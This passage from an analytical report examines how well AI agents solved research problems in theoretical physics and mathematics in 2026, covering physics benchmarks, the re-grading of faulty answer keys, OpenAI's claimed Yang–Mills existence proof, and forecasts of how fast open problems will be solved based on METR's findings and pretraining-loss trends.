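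Many of the remaining proofs do reuse known methods, which is the stronger part of the objection. Leech and colleagues discuss the proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper presenting the proof introduces a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with certain divisors, but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Even so, the number theorist Frank Calegari had not expected anyone to prove such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

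In two of the October proofs, Roman Sauer recognized a technique from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He and Sabine Braun had used it in a paper on curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work. Sauer still called OpenAI's two solutions deeply creative.

Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is whether any procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no procedure can do this for whole numbers. The natural way to extend that result to fractions was to find a formula of a certain kind that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody had found one. The model's proof, in the October paper, does not use such a formula. It relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about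 it on 10 October.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the best evidence of a new idea. Arguments in this area often depend on a code, a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a few random checks reveal errors. Aaronson quotes Moshkovitz calling the code in OpenAI's paper "a completely new bizarre code". It has a strange recursive construction and is neither of the two codes she would have expected to recognize. She thinks a more natural proof may exist. These were her impressions on the first night, of a paper she found almost unreadable, so the unfamiliar presentation may hide a known idea.

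Human mathematicians also reuse methods. Sauer repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture by completing a programme that Richard Hamilton had begun two decades earlier, though he needed important new ideas. Journals also reward new combinations of known methods. The unit distance disproof applied established number theory to a problem in geometry. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended a human paper with the same proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

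These examples show that both AI and people reuse methods, but they can't show which does so more. djbinder could compare counterexamples because it is usually obvious whether a result is one. Judging how new a method is takes a specialist, and in hindsight almost any proof can look like a combination of earlier ideas. A fair test would give specialists unlabeled human and AI proofs of similarly ranked problems and ask them to mark every step they had not seen before. Somebody would first have to rewrite all the proofs in the same style, since the AI papers would otherwise be easy to recognize.

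## Agents in theoretical physics

"Solving a problem" in physics can mean calculating what an accepted theory implies in a particular case, usually as a number or a formula. It can also mean proving that a theory is mathematically consistent, or developing a new theory of nature, which, as Farmer pointed out, needs evidence from observation as well.

Agents have become very good at calculations and have begun to produce proofs. They have not yet led the development of a new theory, and it is unclear how much their other successes will help them do so.

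### Fifty unpublished calculations

In the spring of 2026 Suvrat Raju, a physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave an AI model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). Raju and a colleague then asked other physicists for similar problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the 50 problems they collected, on subjects from fluid flow to cosmology.

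Each problem had to relate to current research, and its answer had to be easy to check, hard to guess and unpublished. Some contributors took results from their notes. More often, contributors changed the conditions in one of their recent papers so that the old method still worked but gave a new answer. A leading specialist could typically solve such a problem in a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring field would need much longer. The collection leaves out important open problems because the organizers advised contributors to publish solutions to those directly. Unlike First Proof, it keeps problems that models had already solved.

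The agents worked from a single prompt without hints and had up to eight hours for most problems. They could search the web and run code on the "realistic" track, but only run code on the "isolated" track. The costs below are based on the companies' list prices.

| Agent's model | With web search | Without web search | Cost per problem, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $2.33 |
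| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 | $0.75 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 | $6.23 |

By the same formula as before, the 95% interval for Astra's 98% is about 90% to almost 100%. Each agent tried each problem only once per track, so Astra's lead of three problems over Claude Opus could be luck, but its lead of 22 over DeepSeek is too large for that.

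Most agents did about as well without web search, although many of the problems rely on formulas from published papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. GLM did better without the web, mainly because with web access it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it into the later ones.

The 98% therefore measures how well an agent can adapt known methods. That is much of what theoretical physicists do, and no single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of these 50 problems. But most of the problems are close to an existing paper, and in First Proof too, similarity to published work was a good predictor of the systems' success.

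### The black hole problem

One of the 50 problems concerns black strings, which are stretched-out black holes. Black holes give off radiation, and the entropy of that radiation rises until a moment called the Page time.

In the theory behind this problem, the entropy corresponds to the area of a surface in curved space, and there are two candidate surfaces. One stretches across the horizon from one side to the other, and its area grows with time. The other ends on a brane, a kind of boundary wall, and its area stays the same. The smaller area gives the entropy, so the Page time is when the growing surface catches up:

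$$A_{\text{across}}(t_{\text{Page}})=A_{\text{brane}}.$$

The task is to find this time in a four-dimensional spacetime with two branes, each tilted π/10 from the vertical. Chandra and colleagues expected a solver to go through four steps:

1. Find an earlier paper that treats the same question in five dimensions.
2. Rework its equations for four dimensions.
3. Write a program to solve them, since no formula gives the solution.
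4. Compare the areas and read off the time.

The third step uses a technique called shooting. Suppose a curve satisfies y″ = 6x and has to run from y = 0 at x = 0 to y = 3 at x = 1. The solver guesses the unknown starting slope and checks where the curve ends. A slope of 0 gives y = 1 at x = 1, and a slope of 1 gives y = 2, so the right slope is 2. The real equations are harder because they break down at the ends of the range, so the solver has to work out an approximate solution there before shooting.

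Raju co-wrote the earlier paper, but the new calculation still took him about a day. Astra got it right with web access. Gemini and GLM used formulas from the right paper but didn't change them from five dimensions to four. Without web access, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek calculated the lengths of curves instead of the areas of surfaces. An expert would have noticed these mistakes quickly.

### Errors in the answer key

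Astra initially scored nearly 90%, according to Kagan-Kans. The organizers then showed it the human solutions and asked it to find its mistakes. In several cases, Astra replied that the mistake was in the human solution, and the contributors agreed after checking.

Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin wrote one of the faulty answers. He now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and says it returns comments on nearly all of them.

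The one problem Astra missed required finding an equation that would produce a given curve. None of the other agents solved it, and Kagan-Kans calls it something of a trick question.

Comparing answers in this way reveals an error only when the expert and the model disagree. If both relied on the same faulty formula, their answers would match and the model would get credit. Some contributors had used AI to solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that a few answers leaked to the companies. Shared errors and leaked answers could mean the true score is slightly below 98%, but they could hardly account for most of the 49 successes.

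Physicists' experience is consistent with this. Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers, and Juan Maldacena uses OpenAI's models for calculations and literature searches. A Turkish physicist reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours, while the original had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculations. This report is weaker evidence than TheoPhysEval because the model may have seen the thesis or papers based on it.

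### The Yale re-grading

The models had looked much worse on earlier physics tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a study based at Yale, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists recheck results from six benchmarks. The physicists reviewed questions in their own subfields and decided whether each apparent mistake was due to the model, the grading software or the question itself.

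| Benchmark | Faulty question or reference answer | Correct answer marked wrong | Real error by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | — | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | — | 2 |

Graders rejected all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at 250 questions from the first four benchmarks, but the model made a real physics error on only 12 of those questions. Adding CritPt and CMT-Benchmark brings the total to 19 real errors in 308 cases.

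Some of the grading mistakes were trivial. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P with a fourth on top. The model's answer was P/(3√6), the reference answer was √6P/18, and the software gave the model no credit. The two are equal:

$$\frac{P}{3\sqrt6}=\frac{P\sqrt6}{3\times 6}=\frac{\sqrt6}{18}P.$$

Other questions had no single right answer. One CritPt challenge is to find the energy of a magnetic system, but the problem doesn't specify which of two common conventions to use, and they give answers that differ by a factor of four.

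The 95% false-alarm rate can't be generalized to all apparent physics errors, because the reviewers looked only at the 250 questions on which every attempt had failed, and faulty questions are bound to be overrepresented there. The corrected scores are a better guide. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 79% on HLE-Physics, 87% on CMT-Benchmark and 87.5% on the CritPt challenges that the reviewers kept.

Most of the rise in the model's CritPt score came before anyone repaired a question. The team could not obtain the official answers, so reviewers worked out their own. The model already scored 83% against these answers on the 56 challenges the reviewers examined. This score depends on the reviewers being right, but they had good reason to be careful, and TheoPhysEval later found similar abilities with new problems.

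In one of its real errors, the model correctly worked out three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves. In another, it applied a rule about the centre of mass to the landing points of an exploding shell, although the rule applies only to the fragments' positions at the same moment and they can land at different times. These errors came from answering the wrong question and applying a result where it doesn't hold, rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge of physics. In a long project, there may be nobody to point out such errors.

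### Whole research projects

A concrete calculation usually comes late in a project, after researchers have read the literature, settled on a question and chosen a method. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the entire process. Forty-two physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks. The original projects lasted about 270 days on average and took more than 8,000 hours in total, or roughly 140 hours each.

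The agent receives a short brief, like one a supervisor might give at the start, and must produce numerical results and a paper. Test scripts check the numbers. A second agent then reviews the paper and the record of the work against requirements that the physicist wrote. An attempt passes only if the numbers are right and it meets every essential requirement.

Each of 22 models tried every task three times. The most successful configuration passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27%.

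One might expect a rate like this even from an agent that hardly ever makes mistakes. If a project had 60 steps and the agent got each one right with probability 98%, independently of the others, it would complete the project

$$0.98^{60}\approx 30\%$$

of the time. But the failures in FrontierPhysics were not mainly an accumulation of small slips. Physicists read through Astra's 168 attempts and found that the main weaknesses of leading agents were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition, rather than gaps in knowledge or errors in carrying out the work.

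The grading agent was GPT-5.6 Sol, which might not have recognized good work. When the team regraded an early round with Claude Opus 5.5, almost all the verdicts on Astra stayed the same, though Claude graded other Claude models more leniently. Reviewers also looked for tasks on which a correct approach would unfairly fail.

*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (Mao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 50 tasks based on published studies, many of them about how matter responds to extremely short, intense pulses of light. Claude Opus 5, the best of seven models, completely resolved the research question in 32.7% of attempts. It met 86% of the criteria for setting up the problem, but only 53% of those for explaining the physical mechanism. Another model graded the attempts here too, and human reviewers agreed with 82% of the judgements they checked.

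Claude Opus 5 resolved 18% of the tasks in all three attempts, about five times the share expected if it had the same chance of resolving every task. Like Astra on the Erdős problems, it resolves some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. This is useful for a physicist who knows which tasks it resolves reliably, but so far the only way to find out is to try them.

### Open questions from papers

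The answers to those projects were known in advance. Malinowski's trial in June 2026 instead used 48 questions that physicists had left open in their papers. The AI claimed to have solved 42 of them. Those physicists responded to 16 of the claims and judged that the AI had solved three of the problems.

Three of 48 is 6%, and three of 16 is 19%, with an interval of 7% to 43%. If the 26 claims without a reply were as good as the 16 with one, about five more would be right, for a total of eight of 48, or 17%. The claims that received replies may not be typical, though, since people might be quicker to answer when a solution looks promising or is obviously wrong.

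Most of the 42 claims never received a verdict. There was no equivalent of Lean to check them, so they were of little use until a few busy specialists had read them. The trial predates GPT-6 Astra, so it probably understates what agents can do now.

Ansari and colleagues provide a more direct comparison with mathematics. They took the kind of agent harness that had succeeded on mathematical conjectures and tried it on several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents made considerably less progress than in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems. There were too few problems to estimate a success rate, and physicists may have picked harder ones. Still, the result suggests that the high scores on calculations do not yet extend to open questions.

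### The Yang–Mills proof

The most ambitious claim about physics so far is a proof. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that physicists now use for every fundamental force except gravity. It helps explain why things weigh what they do. The quarks inside protons and neutrons have very little mass of their own. Most of the mass of ordinary matter comes from their motion and the energy of the force between them (Antipov 2026, *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*).

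Experiments at particle accelerators have confirmed the theory's predictions. But nobody had proved that the full quantum theory makes mathematical sense. To calculate with it, physicists often replace space and time with a grid of points a distance a apart. Everything is well defined on the grid, but the real theory has no grid. A mathematician wants to know that each measurable quantity O approaches a definite value as the grid becomes finer,

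$$\langle O\rangle=\lim_{a\to 0}\langle O\rangle_a,$$

and that these values obey the axioms one expects of any quantum theory compatible with relativity. This is what it means to prove that the theory "exists".

For its Millennium Prize on Yang–Mills theory, the Clay Institute requires a proof that the theory exists and has a "mass gap", a positive energy Δ such that every state except empty space has at least that much. The equations seem to describe massless particles that carry charge, but nobody has seen one. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) recounts that Wolfgang Pauli found a similar theory before Yang and Mills but did not publish it because he could not believe in such particles. For the force that binds quarks, a mass gap would explain why we don't see these massless particles.

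In late October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains only the force itself; quantum chromodynamics, which adds the quarks; and a unified theory that extends the Standard Model of particle physics to extremely small distances. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, lists pure Yang–Mills as a subproblem of the larger result. OpenAI did not claim to have proved the mass gap, which the prize problem also requires, so that problem is still open.

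OpenAI did not publish the proofs at first. It approached David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for an important discovery about Yang–Mills theory, and Gross assembled a committee of five to check the proofs. The physics blogger 4gravitons (*Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026) had thought agents could handle the problem's difficulty, but had expected it to resist AI because mathematical physicists would never agree on which construction counted as a solution.

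On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the Lean definitions for pure Yang–Mills theory matched the standard ones. By 25 November they had finished checking the first submission. They found that OpenAI's formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, but the submission passed stronger tests that they wrote themselves.

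A theorem of this type can be too weak. If it states only that some quantum field theory satisfies the axioms, a theory of particles that never interact would be enough, and mathematicians have had those for decades. The theorem also has to tie the construction to Yang–Mills theory in particular. Five eminent physicists took about a month to work out whether this one did.

### Whether OpenAI overstated the result

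OpenAI's announcement appears to have claimed too much. By 25 November the committee had assessed only the first submission. That day it released the rest, marked as unassessed, with a list of the problems it already knew about. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on, as mathematicians had complained in August.

The delay also caused ill feeling, because outsiders could not examine a result that OpenAI had already announced. The committee still thinks a short check before release is valuable, but it decided to let the physics community set the policy and to hold nothing back in the meantime.

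Other physicists doubt whether the proof matters much to physics, even if all of it is right. It doesn't change any predictions for accelerators, and 4gravitons points out that physicists who want to understand the real world already use well-tested approximations and simulations, and would need a rigorous proof only in unusually controversial cases.

This is a fair objection to calling the result a breakthrough in physics, but not to counting it as a mathematical achievement. Specialists had left the problem alone largely because they considered it too difficult to build a career on. The proof is much weaker evidence that AI can work autonomously, since OpenAI has published little more than a rough timeline of how it was found. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge had also been working on the problem with AI, and posted their unfinished work after OpenAI had its result.

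The claim about the Standard Model sounds the most like new physics. Even if the proof holds up, it will show only that a consistent theory of this kind is possible, and a different theory may describe nature.

### Why agents have not found a new theory

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed an elegant theory that unified three of the four fundamental forces. The simplest version predicted that protons decay after roughly $10^{31}$ years on average. A thousand tonnes of water contains about $3\times10^{32}$ protons, so around 30 of them should decay every year. Experimenters monitored thousands of tonnes of water in underground tanks for years and did not see the predicted decays. Their results showed that the simplest version was wrong, which physicists could not have established by reasoning about its elegance.

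Chandra and colleagues wrote in October that autonomous agents had not yet achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They attribute this to difficulties that arise before experiment. A physicist has to construct a theory, find the right question to ask of it and turn that question into a calculation before the skills TheoPhysEval measures become useful. If the calculation proves too hard, a good physicist looks for a simpler one that is equally interesting. In their experience, current agents are not good at making this change.

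Chandra and colleagues also think agents lack "taste". When asked to suggest new problems, agents tend to dwell on details that a person would find uninteresting. The researchers caution that these are impressions from their own work and conversations, and that they cannot quantify them.

Taste alone doesn't seem to explain the difference from mathematics, since people chose the problem in nearly all of the mathematical successes too, and a physicist could do the same for an agent. Many of the greatest questions in physics are not yet defined precisely enough to hand to an agent. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line of Lean, but "What is dark matter?" can't, because the answer might be a new particle, several particles or a change to the law of gravity, and part of the work is to find out which of these to consider. Kagan-Kans similarly argues that the biggest questions in physics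 are so open that it is unclear how quickly AI can help.

Some problems in physics remain unsolved even though experiments are plentiful. Since 1986 physicists have known of ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures. They can make these materials in an ordinary laboratory and have published an enormous number of measurements, but they still disagree about why the materials behave this way. An agent that understood the data better than people do could make progress without waiting for a new instrument, and laboratories could test its explanation fairly quickly.

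Quantum gravity is at the other extreme. General relativity treats gravity as the curvature of spacetime, and physicists expect quantum effects to become strong at about the Planck energy, which follows from Planck's constant, the speed of light and the strength of gravity:

$$E_{\text{P}}=\sqrt{\frac{\hbar c^5}{G}}\approx 1.2\times10^{19}\text{ GeV}.$$

The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator in the world, collides protons at about 13,600 GeV, which is too low to probe quantum gravity directly by a factor of almost a million billion. Physicists are looking for traces that quantum gravity might leave at lower energies or in light from the early universe.

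Until physicists find such traces, Farmer's objection to an AI theory of quantum gravity stands. An agent could still help by showing that one of the existing candidate theories contradicts itself, or by finding a consequence of one that a feasible experiment could detect. Whether a theory contradicts itself is a mathematical question, and agents are good at those.

### Is physics a year behind mathematics?

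One could object that the absence of an agent-led breakthrough in physics in October 2026 is little evidence of what will happen in 2027, because mathematics looked similar a year earlier. In October 2025, Ernest Ryu was still picking usable fragments out of ChatGPT's wrong proofs, and anyone could have said that AI had made no notable breakthrough in mathematics, but the unit distance result came seven months later.

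The evidence on calculations supports this reply. A leading model failed Raju's problem in the spring, leading models solved about 60% of the problems he had collected by September, and Astra solved 98% of the full set in October. Part of the final jump came from correcting the answer key, and the September set was incomplete, so the real improvement was smaller than these figures suggest, though still very fast. Raju told Kagan-Kans that he does not plan a second version, because physicists had already contributed the hardest problems they could.

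AI models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, ten months before the unit distance disproof. If agents took equally long to get from TheoPhysEval to a comparable result in physics, that result would arrive in August 2027. This date deserves little weight, because it relies on one interval from one subject, and a school contest is very different from research calculations.

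The analogy works best for questions that mathematics can settle. Yang–Mills theory was among the hardest of these, and at least the question of its existence was settled within two months of Navier–Stokes. Agents' progress on calculations and proofs in physics may hardly lag their progress in mathematics.

The case that physics simply lags behind mathematics is weaker for whole projects. The top scores were 27% in FrontierPhysics and 33% in the study by Mao and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about the same on the OEIS conjectures, and its immediate successors did somewhat better, so scores on projects could rise in the same way. But nobody can yet reward good physical judgement in training as reliably as a valid proof, and the graders in both studies were language models. The Yale experiment used similar harnesses on mathematics and physics during the same year and found less progress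 in physics, which also counts against a simple delay.

The comparison with mathematics a year ago does not hold for new physical theories, because choosing between them requires experimental evidence. In October 2025, proving the Riemann hypothesis required only an argument, which an agent could supply in six weeks. Identifying the right theory of quantum gravity first requires a measurement that distinguishes the candidates. Agents might design the instrument, speed up its construction and analyse its data, but they would still have to wait for the events it is meant to detect, as researchers did when searching for proton decay.

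## How forecasts are drawn from the successes so far

Naskręcki's forecast of August 2026 combined a rate with a total. He expected a thousand or more proved conjectures a month, with the pace rising each cycle, and at least a million by the end of December. Suppose August brought 1,000 results and every later month brought g times as many as the month before. The five months add up to a million if

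$$1{,}000\,(1+g+g^2+g^3+g^4)=1{,}000{,}000,$$

and the solution is g ≈ 5.3. The monthly totals would be about 1,000, 5,300, 28,500, 152,000 and 813,000, so four-fifths of the million would arrive in December.

The forecast depends almost entirely on g, the monthly growth factor. Starting from 1,000 results in August, the total by the end of the year would be 5,000 with no growth and only 31,000 if the monthly number doubled each month. Even starting from 2,000, the monthly number would have to multiply by about 4.4 each month to meet the forecast. By comparison, the number of new combinatorics papers on arXiv roughly doubled between January and July, which is growth of about 12% a month.

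Mathematics did speed up that autumn, but far less than the forecast required. OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems, including partial results. To reach 28,500 that month, everyone else would have had to produce about 75 times as much as OpenAI. In late November, Left to Solve, a website that invites people to set their own agents to work on open problems, still listed 57,410 of them. Even if a million other problems had been solved by then, those 57,410 would keep the solved share at about 95%. They could be the last 1% only if mathematicians had started with 5.7 million questions. Naskręcki's forecast will fail even though a few weeks remain before its deadline.

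### Three models of one count

If forecasters extrapolate a growth rate for the number of results, they ignore that a fixed list of problems runs out. They can allow for this with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that somebody solves a given open problem. If the hazard rate is 5% a month, a list of 100 open problems loses about five in the first month and slightly fewer in the second, because only about 95 are left.

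djbinder counted 32 of the top 100 problems as resolved in six months. If we assume all 100 were open at the start, 68% were still open after those six months. What percentage should we expect to still be open a year later, 18 months after the start?

If the hazard is constant, each half-year leaves 68% of the remaining problems open. After three half-years the share still open is

$$0.68^3\approx 0.314,$$

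so about 69 of the 100 problems are solved.

Now suppose that only 40 of the 100 were ever within reach of these methods. Solving 32 of them leaves 8, or 20% of the 40. If the hazard for those 40 is constant, the number of reachable problems still open after three half-years is

$$40\times 0.2^3\approx 0.3,$$

so the total stops at about 40.

Finally, suppose that all 100 are within reach and the hazard doubles every six months, as it might if agents keep getting better. The second half-year then does as much as two of the first kind and the third does as much as four, which makes seven in all:

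$$0.68^{1+2+4}=0.68^7\approx 0.067.$$

About 93 problems are solved. The answer is the same whether the hazard jumps every six months or climbs smoothly.

| Model | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 32 | 54 | 69 |
| Only 40 problems within reach | 32 | 38 | 40 |
| Hazard doubles every six months | 32 | 69 | 93 |

All three models give 32 problems solved after six months because each has a number that can be adjusted to produce that result. The count therefore can't favour one model over the others, though a second count of the same list could. The assumption that 40 problems are within reach is also arbitrary. With 60 within reach, the same calculation would give 54 solved after 18 months, and with 80 it would give 63.

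Luck adds less uncertainty than the choice of forecasting model. The formula used earlier for success rates gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 42% for 32 successes out of 100. With a constant hazard, that means 56 to 80 problems solved after 18 months, a range that includes neither 40 nor 93. The true range is somewhat wider, since one new AI model can solve many problems at once.

Older data show that the hazard must have risen greatly at some point, because people solved fewer than 32 of these problems in the 34 years before 2026. But the data so far would look much the same whether the hazard jumped once and then stayed steady or has just begun a long climb. The dates within the six months don't distinguish these possibilities either, because OpenAI saved up results and released them on one day. To choose between the models, forecasters have to look for reasons why the hazard should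 rise or fall.

### Faster research at Anthropic

The hazard would keep rising if the models behind the agents kept improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR spent eleven weeks with internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

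Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

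METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. METR also said that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

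Some readers of the report see a smaller or less lasting change. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), points out that OpenAI's models went through a similar one-time doubling of pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's went through theirs only in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic was late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, and its coding agents may have contributed little to its speed-up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fits the same graph with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, but argues that the unreleased ones rule this out.

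These objections matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether AI is speeding up its own development. They matter less for the hazard on open problems, which can keep doubling even if models improve at a steady pace. Suppose the hazard h rises exponentially with the capability score c, so that $h=Ae^{bc}$ for some constants A and b, and the score rises by v points a year. The hazard then doubles every

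$$\frac{\ln 2}{bv}\text{ years.}$$

Doubling v halves the time the hazard takes to double. If the hazard used to double every year, it would now double every six months, as in the third model. If it used to double every ten years, it would now take five, and the constant-hazard model would be a good approximation for 2027. Nobody has measured b for open problems, so METR's findings support a rising hazard but don't show how fast it rises.

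The relation between a score and the difficulty of a task may not be this smooth. METR also rates models by their time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated these horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people between two and thirty minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first increase would expect the second too early.

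METR warns that the acceleration may hold only for well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade, and not for messier work. This limitation is serious for most of physics but minor for a theorem that someone can state in Lean, since few tasks are better specified.

Companies can also raise the hazard by spending more on each problem, but this looks expensive. On the 492 OEIS conjectures, each tenfold increase in spending raised the share solved by around ten percentage points. Doubling the hazard on djbinder's list would raise the share solved in six months by 22 points, from 32% to 54%. If spending had the same effect there, this would take about $10^{2.2}$, or 150, times as much money. The effect may not be the same, because the two lists are very different, but the estimate suggests that if the hazard doubled twice in a year, most of the increase would have to come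 from better models.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

A different measure of progress comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict text. If the model gives probability p to the piece of text that comes next, its loss on that piece is −ln p. The average loss over a long text is the log-perplexity, and a lower value means better predictions.

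In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that such predictions are the key to understanding progress in AI. The figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). If the figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the right continuation rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

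In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, the time this takes at the new rate is between

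$$\frac{0.76-0.70}{0.156}\approx0.38\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{0.76-0.68}{0.156}\approx0.51\text{ years},$$

or five to six months. At the old rate it would take 2.7 to 3.6 years. The steeper line covers less than a year of one company's models, so everything depends on whether it continues.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a good reason to doubt this. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and then released a model in which, by its president's account, two years of research came to fruition at once. If so, the steep fall is a backlog clearing, and the loss should soon go back to falling more slowly. Applied to open problems, this would mean a large jump in the hazard during 2026 followed by a much flatter stretch. Pachocki, on the other hand, thinks that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Raschka (2026), in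 *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, draws the more modest conclusion that pretraining has not stopped delivering gains, which is true on either account.

Loss is also an incomplete guide to progress in mathematics. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Since a proof that Lean accepts is an ideal reward for reinforcement learning, models could keep improving at mathematics even if pretraining slowed down.

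The measures also disagree about 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note of 5 December on the discrepancy. OpenAI's loss breaks sharply from its earlier trend, but two broad capability indices do not. The researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a longer output. If they are right, a model might be much better at open research problems, where an agent may write for hours or days, than its index score implies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

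### A hard remainder

The hazard could fall even while models improve, because agents solve the easier problems first. Suppose half of the 100 problems each have a 56% chance of being solved in any six months and the other half have an 8% chance. The average is 32%, so the first count would again be 32. But after 18 months the total is

$$50\,(1-0.44^3)+50\,(1-0.92^3)\approx 46+11=57,$$

compared with 69 if all the problems were equally hard. No problem has become harder and none is out of reach. The average hazard falls only because those that remain were harder from the start.

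Something like this is almost certainly true of any real list, and Astra's results on Epoch AI's Erdős problems were even more uneven. A strict limit of 40 is a much stronger claim. It means that better models using the same general methods would make no progress on the other 60, which failures alone can't show.

If agents have mostly been completing programmes that mathematicians had already developed, the supply of such programmes limits what agents can solve. Willison (2026) quotes a warning from Tao, written after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, that people are now mining good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". Tao adds that even a rumour about someone's project can set off a massive AI effort to solve the problem first, so mathematicians may stop sharing promising directions. That would slow the agents too, because the Navier–Stokes result followed a route that Córdoba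 and Martínez-Zoroa had published.

Solving one problem can make others easier, as the unit distance disproof seems to have done for another Erdős conjecture. Agents can read each new proof within hours. This raises the rate at which they solve the remaining problems, while the loss of the easier problems lowers it. Nobody has measured either effect so far.

### From some mathematics to all of it

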